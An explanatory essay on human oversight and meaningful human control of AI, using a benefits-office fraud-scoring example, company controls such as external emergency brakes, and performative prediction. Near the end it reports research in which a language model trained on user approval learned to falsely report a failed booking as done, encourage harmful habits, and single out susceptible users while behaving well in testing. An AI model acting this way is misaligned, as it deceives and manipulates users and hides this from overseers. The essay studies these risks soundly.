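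Some of the office's errors are easy to detect. If a missing payslip has raised an honest claim's score to 17, the caseworker can see the gap in the file and ask for the document. But a fraudulent claim with a score of 2 may contain nothing that looks wrong. She also can't see the regional bias, because each northern file looks reasonable by itself.

She knows what an ordinary claim looks like, which helps her identify errors, but the score comes without an explanation and she seldom learns how her past suspensions turned out. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes as one of the things that help overseers interpret what they see.

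She can pay any claim that reaches her desk, so she can remedy a single bad score. But when a claim scores 19 or 20, an automatic rule stops the money before she opens the file. She can't remedy a faulty model, because she can't pause the scoring or order retraining. She can alert a manager, which the framework counts as an intervention, but that helps only if the manager acts.

The caseworker therefore comes closest to meeting the conditions when the model flags an honest claim and the file shows why the flag is wrong. Even then, each condition reduces the number of households she protects. Suppose the model flags 100 honest claims, and 60 of the files contain evidence of the mistake. She notices it in 30 of them, and in 27 of those she acts before the household misses its rent. An override that always worked in time would raise the number of households she protects from 27 to 30. Enough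 time and training to notice every visible mistake would raise it to 54, assuming she still acted in time in 90% of cases. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why improving her power to override the model may help least.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises what an overseer needs, according to the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, command of her own actions (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. The savings target threatens the caseworker's motivation. She has the authority to pay a claim with a score of 18, but if paying it looks careless to her manager, she has a good reason not to.

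### How Microsoft states the view

Companies that build AI now make similar commitments about their own systems. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

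Revell reports that the draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Unlike Article 14, which concerns what the overseer can do, a code like this one is meant to shape how the model behaves.

Suppose the office replaces its score with an AI agent that handles claims from start to finish. Suspending a payment requires a caseworker's signature, but she is on leave. To preserve human control, the agent would have to leave the claim unfinished. If it stopped the payment without her signature, her authority would give her very little control.

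A written code can't guarantee that a model will follow it, and in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues for controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. He reasons that because nobody can trace a model's behaviour to specific training data or settings, a company that uses a model remains responsible for what it does, whatever the provider has promised. Nadella recommends treating models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's influence even if they mean no harm. Companies already manage such people with measures such as limited access and activity logs.

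Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. A company can also use models to check one another, but it may then have one system it doesn't understand monitoring another. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), published after the essay, describes Nadella's seven rules for companies. Under the emergency-brake rule, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

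An external brake is a stronger protection than a model's trained willingness to stop, because it can still work when the training has failed. But people still have to decide when to use it, and it carries the danger that Herrmann saw in stop buttons. If a caseworker halted the agent mid-batch, it might already have suspended forty payments but sent none of the letters that explain how to appeal. Article 14 addresses this problem by requiring a "safe state", which for the office would mean restoring the payments or sending the letters by hand.

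### When authority exists only on paper

The main objection to this view is that a person can have the right to intervene but no real influence, like the team leader who countersigns ninety suspensions in a morning without reading them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. They may then take the blame for failures they could not have stopped.

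This is likely to be common because people are poor at watching passively for long periods, productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly, and relying on AI can erode the expertise they need to check it. In experiments, overseers often miss errors. Adding another overseer doesn't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. The same could happen in the office if the caseworker suspends doubtful claims because the team leader will check them, and the team leader signs because the caseworker has read the file.

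Defenders of oversight reply that these jobs are badly designed and should be redesigned. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as learning where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers. The groups then sketched interfaces they thought would help, but the workshops don't show whether these designs would have helped them catch more errors.

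The office could have the team leader examine nine suspensions, some chosen at random and others because the caseworker disagreed with the score, instead of signing all ninety. At twenty minutes each, the nine would take three hours. The other 81 would go ahead without her signature, so she would have less formal authority, but she could now find mistakes and have the payments restored. If she overturned three of the randomly chosen suspensions, her manager would have a reason to review the rest.

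If defenders of this view blame every failure of oversight on poor design, no evidence could ever count against it. Gaube and colleagues avoid this problem by making reduced harm the test. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, such as those with many interacting AI agents, and that what these systems can do may have to be limited before deployment.

Better design also depends on people other than the overseer. The team leader can't choose to spend twenty minutes on each file or sign fewer of them. Her managers decide that, and if they need the savings by March, they may prefer that she sign all ninety.

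## The view that control means answering to human reasons

Suppose the managers relent and give the team leader twenty minutes for every file. She now has authority, information and time, but the score may still depend on things that nobody at the office cares about, such as whether a claimant applied on paper. Some philosophers think that what the score depends on matters more than who signs the decision. In their view, people have *meaningful human control* over a system if it responds to their reasons for wanting one outcome rather than another, and if somebody understands it well enough to answer for what it does.

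### From the button to the reasons

The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners wanted people to stay in control of lethal force, and some scholars argued that an operator should have to initiate each attack. But an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has little control over the attack. A commander who knows a weapon's limits, and sends it only where it can't mistake a fishing boat for a warship, may control an attack even if she isn't there to approve it.

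Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore looked for a definition of control that doesn't depend on where the person stands. They started from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wanted to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if these are caused by genes, upbringing and circumstances. Fischer and Ravizza argued that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two parts.

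One condition for guidance control is that the process behind the action is "moderately reason-responsive". This means the process can recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street and know that he should help, but be unable to leave the house. He lacks guidance control over staying indoors because he recognises the reason to go out but can't act on it.

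The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them, and her evidence has to support both beliefs. This rules out brainwashing, which can leave someone responding flexibly to reasons that belong to somebody else. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can still meet the condition. She knows that the method is random, so she still has to answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the same can be true of someone who hands a decision to an AI system.

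### Tracking and tracing

They adapt the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The conditions apply to the whole sociotechnical system, not just its software.

- *Tracking*: the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate people from the result.
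- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. On his definition, you know that it is raining only if you would believe it was raining if it were, and would not believe it if it weren't. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes.

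The benefits office's system has to track both the facts of a claim and the office's reasons. It should treat an honest claim differently from a fraudulent one, and it should behave differently if the office's reasons change. Suppose a court rules that a late payslip is no longer grounds for suspension. A model trained on last year's decisions will keep giving high scores to claims with late payslips, so the system doesn't track the new reason until somebody retrains the model or changes the rules for using it.

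A system can get good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A system can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the office's model flags the claims the office would want flagged and adjusts when the rules change. The vendor's engineers know its weaknesses, but they think the office is responsible for how it is used. The office manager accepts full responsibility, but she believes the model never makes mistakes. This system meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, because no single person both understands it and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn of the same gap between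 a weapon's programmers and its commanders.

Suppose the manager has had good training, can run any test she likes, and knows that she will have to answer for any harm. But most of the fraudulent claims in the training data arrived on paper, so the model gives high scores to paper forms. She would have found this in an afternoon of testing. The system passes tracing because she is in a position to understand it, but it fails tracking because nobody at the office wants honest people to lose their rent money because they don't own a computer.

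A system can fail both conditions even when a person has the final say. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses Herbert, an executive who turns down a job applicant called April because an AI system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert could have overruled it, but he had no reason to, because it gives no explanation and its accreditation gives him good grounds to think it fair. The system fails tracking because it responds to April's race and gender, which are no reason to reject her. Herbert can't justify the recommendation, so the system also fails tracing unless someone else in the chain understands it and expects to answer for it.

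### What people want now and what they want overall

Tracking requires some way of sorting reasons, because people have many at once. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged them by how closely they bear on a particular action. *Proximal* reasons are immediate and narrow, such as a driver's intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and further removed from the action, such as her plan to get home safely, the traffic laws and society's values. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) says more simply that distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons explain how it carries the strategy out.

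A system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distal ones. Suppose a caseworker wants to clear her queue by five o'clock, and an AI assistant drafts suspension letters as fast as she can click. It is doing what she wants now. But the letters leave out the notice that the law requires the office to give claimants, and she joined the office to help people keep their homes. If asked on a quieter day, she would say the assistant wasn't doing what she wanted.

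Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule for such conflicts. The system should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass, it should act on the most proximal. In their example, Lucy asks to take the wheel of her automated car, and the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes back control because her wish to drive has come into conflict with safety, a more distal reason.

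The rule gives a sensible result in Lucy's case, but a more distal reason isn't always more important. The minister's savings target is more distal than a caseworker's reason for restoring a family's rent before the weekend, so the rule, read literally, would give the target priority.

### Four properties to design for

Engineers can't do much with an instruction to track moral reasons, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four more practical properties.

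1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and the AI stays within it. Makers of automated cars already specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself. The moral version adds where it ought to. (A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it on nails.)
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of each other, the environment and the domain.
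3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their examples is an employer that uses AI to score job applicants' recorded interviews for traits such as creativity, based on their expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the applicants who reach it. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores. This employer would struggle with the second property, because its recruiters can't tell whether the model measures what they mean by creativity. It would also struggle with the third if it held a recruiter responsible for an unfair rejection when she could change only the pass mark. The benefits office lacks the third property whenever it puts a caseworker's name on a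 suspension that an automatic rule imposed.

An organisation could claim to have all four properties on paper. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on using drone swarms in disasters, Longo (2026) warns that organisations tend to turn principles such as meaningful human control into logs, checklists and formal authorisations. Operators may then be formally responsible but have no practical way to object, like the team leader who signed ninety suspensions in a morning.

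### Attempts to measure it

If meaningful human control is a real property of systems, it should be measurable. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that scores how far each person who might influence the car can exert meaningful control. Two more recent studies put people in front of a working system.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept to a fixed speed, and the drivers shared the steering with an automated system while overtaking traffic on a country road. In one mode, haptic shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, traded control, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel firmly enough, and the automation gradually resumed once the driver had stopped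 doing so for more than a second. Each driver completed four runs in each mode. In every run, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

After each run, drivers rated statements based on three of the four properties, such as whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. No statement covered the moral domain because it was the same in both modes. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, but found only one, which was that the less drivers and the automation pulled against each other, the more drivers felt that the car understood them.

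The car followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to its drivers. Those settings suited some drivers better than others.

George and colleagues had expected drivers who reacted quickly to the failure to feel more in control, but drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control. Complacency doesn't explain this well, because drivers using shared control both felt more in control and reacted faster than those using traded control. Drivers who react late may feel more in control because they have to make a bigger correction. If so, a caseworker who fixes a problem with a family's rent at the last minute might feel more in control than one who prevented it weeks earlier by correcting an address.

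The drivers were all students and researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method rather than as findings about drivers in general. The study still gives a reason to distrust questionnaires as evidence of control, because people could feel that a machine was following their intentions when it was not.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the feeling of control from its effects. In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would run out of beds, 21 people without medical training played a doctor in a simulated pandemic. They had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. They worked alone first, and then in three kinds of team, whose order was random. In one, an AI agent gave advice. In another, the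 person assigned some of the patients to the agent. In the third, the agent decided every case by itself, following instructions it had received beforehand.

The study measured three kinds of control. Subjective control was how much participants felt in control and how content they were with the decisions. Normative control was the share of decisions that a medical expert judged to follow ethical guidelines. Moral control was how well the decisions matched values the participant had stated earlier, such as whether younger patients should have priority.

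The type of team had no statistically detectable effect on how much control people felt they had. It did affect compliance with the guidelines, which averaged 54 percent. Compliance was highest when the person and the agent divided the patients, lower when the agent decided everything, and lowest when people worked alone, although the difference between the last two could have been chance.

Compliance with the guidelines is a doubtful measure of control. Participants working alone made every decision themselves, yet they had the lowest score. They may have known what they wanted but been bad at triage. They also always worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is weak evidence, since a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence.

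The measure of moral control worked worst. On a scale from −1 to +1, the averages for all four arrangements were close to zero. Even when an agent programmed with the participant's own stated values made every decision, the average was −0.14. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their method of finding out people's values was unsuitable. This seems likely, because a few yes-or-no questions about age or marriage probably don't capture what someone cares about when deciding who gets the last bed.

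So neither study measured tracking directly. To do that, researchers would have to change a person's reasons, or the facts that bear on them, and see whether the system's behaviour changed to match. Information theory offers one way to measure how much the outcome depends on the person.

### Agents that act before anyone looks

AI agents make the gap between proximal and distal reasons harder to notice, because they take many steps before anyone reviews them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. It declines some meetings because the slot is taken and others because the topic seems minor. Each refusal is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted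 supervision. She considers mentoring them one of her main duties, but she could not have noticed the problem from any single refusal.

If she approved every message herself, she would have no use for the agent, but if she read only occasional summaries, the students might already have given up on her by the time she saw them. Baum and colleagues propose that she control the agent in advance by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the wider considerations it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. She doesn't have to foresee everything, because she can let the agent work, inspect the pattern of what it did, and revise the agenda.

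The agent from the last section, which handles benefit claims from start to finish, could have an agenda too. Its purpose might be to pay the right amount on time. It might have no power to stop a payment without notice and be required to give families with children the benefit of the doubt. It might have to stop and call a manager if it began suspending northern claims much more often than southern ones.

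Because the agent might ignore a written agenda, Baum and colleagues want three kinds of mechanism to enforce it: training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, limits built into the way it makes decisions, and outside barriers such as restricted access and automatic monitors. They also argue that the person who sets the agenda has to answer for the results even when she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering for the results means explaining and justifying what happened, which is different from accepting blame.

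This suits agents better than asking someone to watch every step, but it moves much of the difficulty to the inspection. At thirty items an hour, the research leader's agent would handle 1,200 in a forty-hour week. She can't read them all, so she has to rely on counts, and she will find the missing students only if she thinks to count refusals by type of person. Baum and colleagues recognise that inspection can fail, and that so can writing the agenda, translating it into a form the agent can use, and getting the agent to comply. They give a philosophical account of how such control should work, which does not establish that it works in practice.

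### Whose reasons count

The minister wants savings, the caseworker wants to be fair, and the claimant wants her rent paid. A system can't always track all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons it should track, requiring only that they be human. They accept the awkward consequence that a weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knows it can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons, though they are bad, and she is clearly to blame.

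One way to exclude bad reasons is to distinguish the considerations that move someone from those that really count in favour of an action. According to Kozlovski, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that systems should track only the second kind. An automated car could then refuse to help its owner run over a neighbour's flower bed. But Kozlovski asks what the car should do if a gambling addict tells it to drive to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but a car that overrules its passengers' choice of destination would be objectionable too. The designers could put destinations outside the car's moral domain, but they would then be deciding whose reasons count.

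Kozlovski's main objection is that even good reasons often don't determine what to do. For example, two patients may need the same organ, one of them younger and the other a parent of three. There may be no common unit for weighing youth against parenthood. A system that gave each factor an exact weight would produce an answer, but the precision would be artificial, and a doctor who followed it would struggle to explain why the other patient had to wait. The system could flag such cases and leave them to a person. That would keep responsibility clear, but if these cases are common, the system may not be much use.

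Baum and colleagues answer part of the objection by tying reasons to roles. The research leader has a duty to her students because she supervises them, so the agent should track the reasons that come with her roles, as she sets them out in the agenda. She should also write the agenda so that other people can challenge it. This works well for one person and her agent. But in the benefits office, the roles of the minister, the manager and the caseworker give them conflicting reasons, and the claimant has no role in running the system.

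The objection succeeds against anyone who calls a system "under meaningful human control" without saying whose reasons it tracks. It is weaker against the more specific claim that the office's score tracks the minister's reasons and not the claimants'. That claim is informative, and the office could test it by finding out whose change of mind would change the scores. A definition of control can't settle whether the minister's reasons should prevail, which is a question for politics and the courts.

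### When the AI has shaped the reasons

Suppose a new caseworker arrives with no opinion about the two halves of the city. After two years of seeing higher scores for northern claims, she finds northern claims suspicious. She tells the vendor that the model should give more weight to where people live, and the vendor makes the change. If she had asked for less weight, the vendor would have done that instead. The system therefore tracks her reasons, even though she formed them by seeing its scores.

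Defenders can point out that guidance control requires a person's decision-making to be her own, and that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say manipulation, subliminal persuasion, strong nudging and indoctrination prevent this. But nobody manipulated the caseworker. She drew a natural conclusion from the numbers her employer gave her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which adapts the idea of ownership to systems, requires someone to understand the system and expect to answer for it, but doesn't separately test where anyone's reasons came from.

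A stronger reply is that tracing already covers the problem, because it requires someone to understand how using the system may affect the world, including the caseworkers' judgement. On this reading, a manager who knows the model's error rate but has never considered how using it changes her staff's judgement doesn't understand the system well enough. This reading makes tracing much harder to satisfy, but without it a system could meet both conditions because using it had led people to want what it already does.

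The manager couldn't find out where the caseworker's distrust of northern claims came from just by asking her. The drivers in the simulator felt understood by a car that was following a fixed path, and the caseworker may likewise feel sure that her suspicions come from experience even if they came from the model. The office could instead hide the scores from a randomly chosen half of its new caseworkers for a year, while giving both groups a similar mix of claims. If only those who see the scores come to distrust northern claims, the distrust came from the model, even if they hold it sincerely.

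## The view that the feedback loop steers and nobody chose the result

The caseworker did not decide to distrust northern claims, and the vendor did not want her to. The model's scores shaped her suspicions, and the vendor then adjusted the model to match her suspicions. Some researchers think many social outcomes now come about this way. They expect the search for a person in control to fail, because the outcome emerges over many rounds in which people respond to models that learn from them.

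In *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues call this mutual change coevolution. They focus on recommender systems, which suggest products, songs, posts or routes and learn from what people then choose. Librarians and television advertisements influenced people too, but a recommender tailors its suggestions to each person, records the response, and can retrain with little human supervision.

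One of their examples is Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off the congested highways and through its narrow, hilly streets, and the traffic got so bad that residents couldn't leave their driveways. Each driver wanted a quicker trip and each app searched for one, but nobody wanted the jam that resulted. The apps also base their next suggestions on current travel times, which depend on where they have just sent people.

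### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models such loops mathematically. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model settings, θ, that give the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error, or *loss*, on one observation z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

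PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the world they are about. This gives "the best model" two meanings. A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it has brought about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when every model is judged on the data it would itself bring about.

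Suppose a food app predicts what share of its users will order a certain noodle dish and displays the prediction next to the dish. People like to order what they think is popular. If θ is the predicted share, the share who actually order is

p = 0.4 + 0.5θ

The app starts with a prediction of zero, and 40 percent order the dish. It retrains and predicts 0.40, so 60 percent order. The next predictions are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, and they eventually settle at 0.80. At that point 80 percent order the dish, so the prediction is exactly right. An auditor who compared predictions with orders would find nothing wrong, but half of those orders would disappear if the app went back to predicting zero.

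Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss function has a minimum upward curvature, γ, and a maximum rate, β, at which its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the noodle example, ε is 0.5, and γ and β are both 2 for squared error, so the condition holds and the distance halves each round, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

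If people respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose everyone takes a side road when an app predicts it will be clear, and nobody does when the app predicts a jam. Each prediction makes itself false, and an app that learns from the last result will alternate between the two predictions forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which drivers leaving a concert all follow the "fastest" route and congest it.

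The benefits office is a borderline case. If caseworkers divide their investigations in proportion to the recorded fraud rates, the response is exactly one for one, so the condition fails and every split is stable. The two-to-one gap persisted, and a three-to-one gap would have too.

### Why accuracy rewards predictability

The noodle app's stable point is not its optimal one. With squared error, the loss is (1 − θ)² for each person who orders the dish and θ² for each person who doesn't. The expected loss is therefore

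p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = 0.40 − 0.3θ

The average error falls steadily as θ rises. It is 0.16 at the stable point. At θ = 1, the app predicts that everyone will order the dish but only 90 percent do, so the prediction is now off by ten percentage points, yet the average error is down to 0.10.

This is because squared error has two parts: (p − θ)², which measures how badly the app has misjudged the share, and p(1 − p), which measures how hard it is to guess what any one person will do. These are 0 and 0.16 at the stable point, and 0.01 and 0.09 at the optimal point. The total error is lower at the optimal point because customers are easier to predict, even though the estimate of the share is slightly worse. Accuracy alone therefore rewards making people more predictable, even if nobody at the company cares how many noodles they eat.

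Perdomo and colleagues' own example, a coin that becomes more biased the more biased the model says it is, has a similar pattern, with an optimal prediction more extreme than the stable one. They also proved a limit on the gap. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the stable and optimal points are no more than 2Lε/γ apart. In the noodle example this allows a gap of up to 0.5, and the real gap is 0.2. When people respond strongly to predictions the limit isn't very reassuring, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal. They developed methods for minimising performative risk directly. ("Optimal" here means best for the person who wants a low error, who may not be the person ordering dinner.)

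An app that simply retrains would stop at 0.80, even if no one studied how its predictions affect people. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable by looking only at the data that results from its use, but finding the optimal model requires knowing how people would respond to the alternatives. The app would reach 0.90 only if somebody tried different predictions and kept those with the lowest error, or built a system that did this automatically.

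The basic theory also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first, so if the app went back to predicting zero, orders would drop straight back to 40 percent. In practice, orders might stay higher because customers had come to like noodles.

Some predictions are made for their performative effects. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that use predictions to find and help students who are unlikely to graduate. If the help works, the student graduates and the prediction turns out to be false, so a district that judged its model only by accuracy would count that success as an error.

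### Systems that can change what people want

A system that learns to give people what they want faces a similar problem if it can also change what they want. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward that stands for a person's preferences, and they treat those preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a system whose actions can change the person's preferences as well as the rest of the world. The same action may then score well by her preferences today and badly by those she has next year, so someone has to decide which preferences count.

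Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who wants never to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. When each step is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, the first showing scores −100 and each later one scores +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, even if nobody gave it that aim. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders that maximise clicks over time come close to this design, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

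They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count. The table covers five of them.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first dislike |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and pulls him back if he changes his mind |
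| The person's at the next moment only | It may serve clickbait, which pleases people now but costs their trust later |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | In Bob's case, it can only do nothing |

All eight either allow influence that people may not want or can make the system too cautious to be useful. Retraining on fresh feedback doesn't solve the problem, because once Bob has changed, he will sincerely approve of what the system did.

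These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics could describe welcome influence. Bob's numbers might also describe a student who hates her first piano lessons and later loves to play. Someone has to judge whether a case is manipulation or teaching, because that can't be determined from the equations.

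A follow-up, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), tested whether such incentives affect real language models by repeatedly training a small one on approval from simulated users. The model learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves and behaved well with everyone else, which would make the problem easy to miss in testing. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

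The simulated users were language models, and the researchers chose how susceptible to make them, so the experiment can't measure how many real users would reward manipulation. It does show that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, and Williams and colleagues reasonably think at least a few do.

More recent work explores how to limit influence. *Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) compares how a person's preferences develop with a system and how they would develop under a reference policy. It would cap both the total difference and the largest shift in any one step. To use such a cap, a developer needs a believable baseline. In the benefits office, the new caseworkers who don't see the scores could provide one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population rather than a single user, where people also influence each other and circumstances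 change.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Recommenders may make each person's choices more varied while making the whole population's choices less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Suppose ten people each listen to a different band. After a year of recommendations, they all listen to the same five bands. Each person now hears five bands instead of one, but the group as a whole hears five instead of ten.

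*Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for using physics to study society, presents the diversity paradox as an established effect. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues cast doubt on half of it in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). They simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each simulated person took the recommender's suggestion with a fixed probability, called the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose independently. They tried eight recommenders and five adoption rates, from 0 to 100 percent, and retrained the recommenders every month.

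Barlacchi and colleagues measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over the items and rises as it concentrates on a few. At the end of the two years, higher adoption generally went with more varied individual consumption, clearly on Last.fm and only slightly on Amazon. But when they held adoption fixed and followed people from month to month, individual variety fell in every case. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

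Recommendations can't be the whole explanation for the loss of variety, because variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody followed any recommendations. Much of the loss may come from how the simulated people choose for themselves, since 40 percent of the items they consider are their own past favourites and another 40 percent are general bestsellers. On Last.fm, people who followed recommendations ended up with more varied listening than people who didn't. A listener's tastes may therefore narrow over two years and still be broader than they would have been without the recommender.

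The collective results depended on the setting. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the changes were mild. A simpler method there, ItemKNN, suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, and it made listening more varied for individuals and for the group.

### Recommendations in cities

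*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) reports a similar simulation of where people go in New York and Tokyo, with the recommenders retrained every week. With one neural-network recommender and full adoption in New York, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so people spread their visits more evenly. But the coefficient for the city's venues rose by about 47 percent, to 0.7, as visits concentrated on already popular places. ItemKNN was again an exception and slightly reduced the inequality between venues.

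These comparisons show what happens when people follow recommendations, but they don't separate the effect of retraining. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, isolated that effect by also running each recommender trained once and never updated. They simulated where residents of Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco ate over about three years, with 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each city. The residents kept their real daily schedules, travelled realistic distances, and couldn't be recommended a restaurant that was already full.

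With every algorithm and in every city, at least a fifth of the venues lost all their visits from simulated residents. Retraining accounted for more than half of this loss, which was heaviest in less active, lower-income neighbourhoods. (These venues hadn't necessarily gone out of business. The simulation left out most of their real customers when it counted lost visits, and a venue counted as lost after three months without a simulated one.)

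The algorithms also affected who ate near whom. The ones that best predicted people's past visits led to the most segregation by income, and the most accurate one left people 15 to 21 percent more segregated than they really are. A company that chose its recommender by the usual accuracy test would have picked that one. It couldn't have seen the added segregation in the test results, because the test uses visits that the recommender hadn't influenced.

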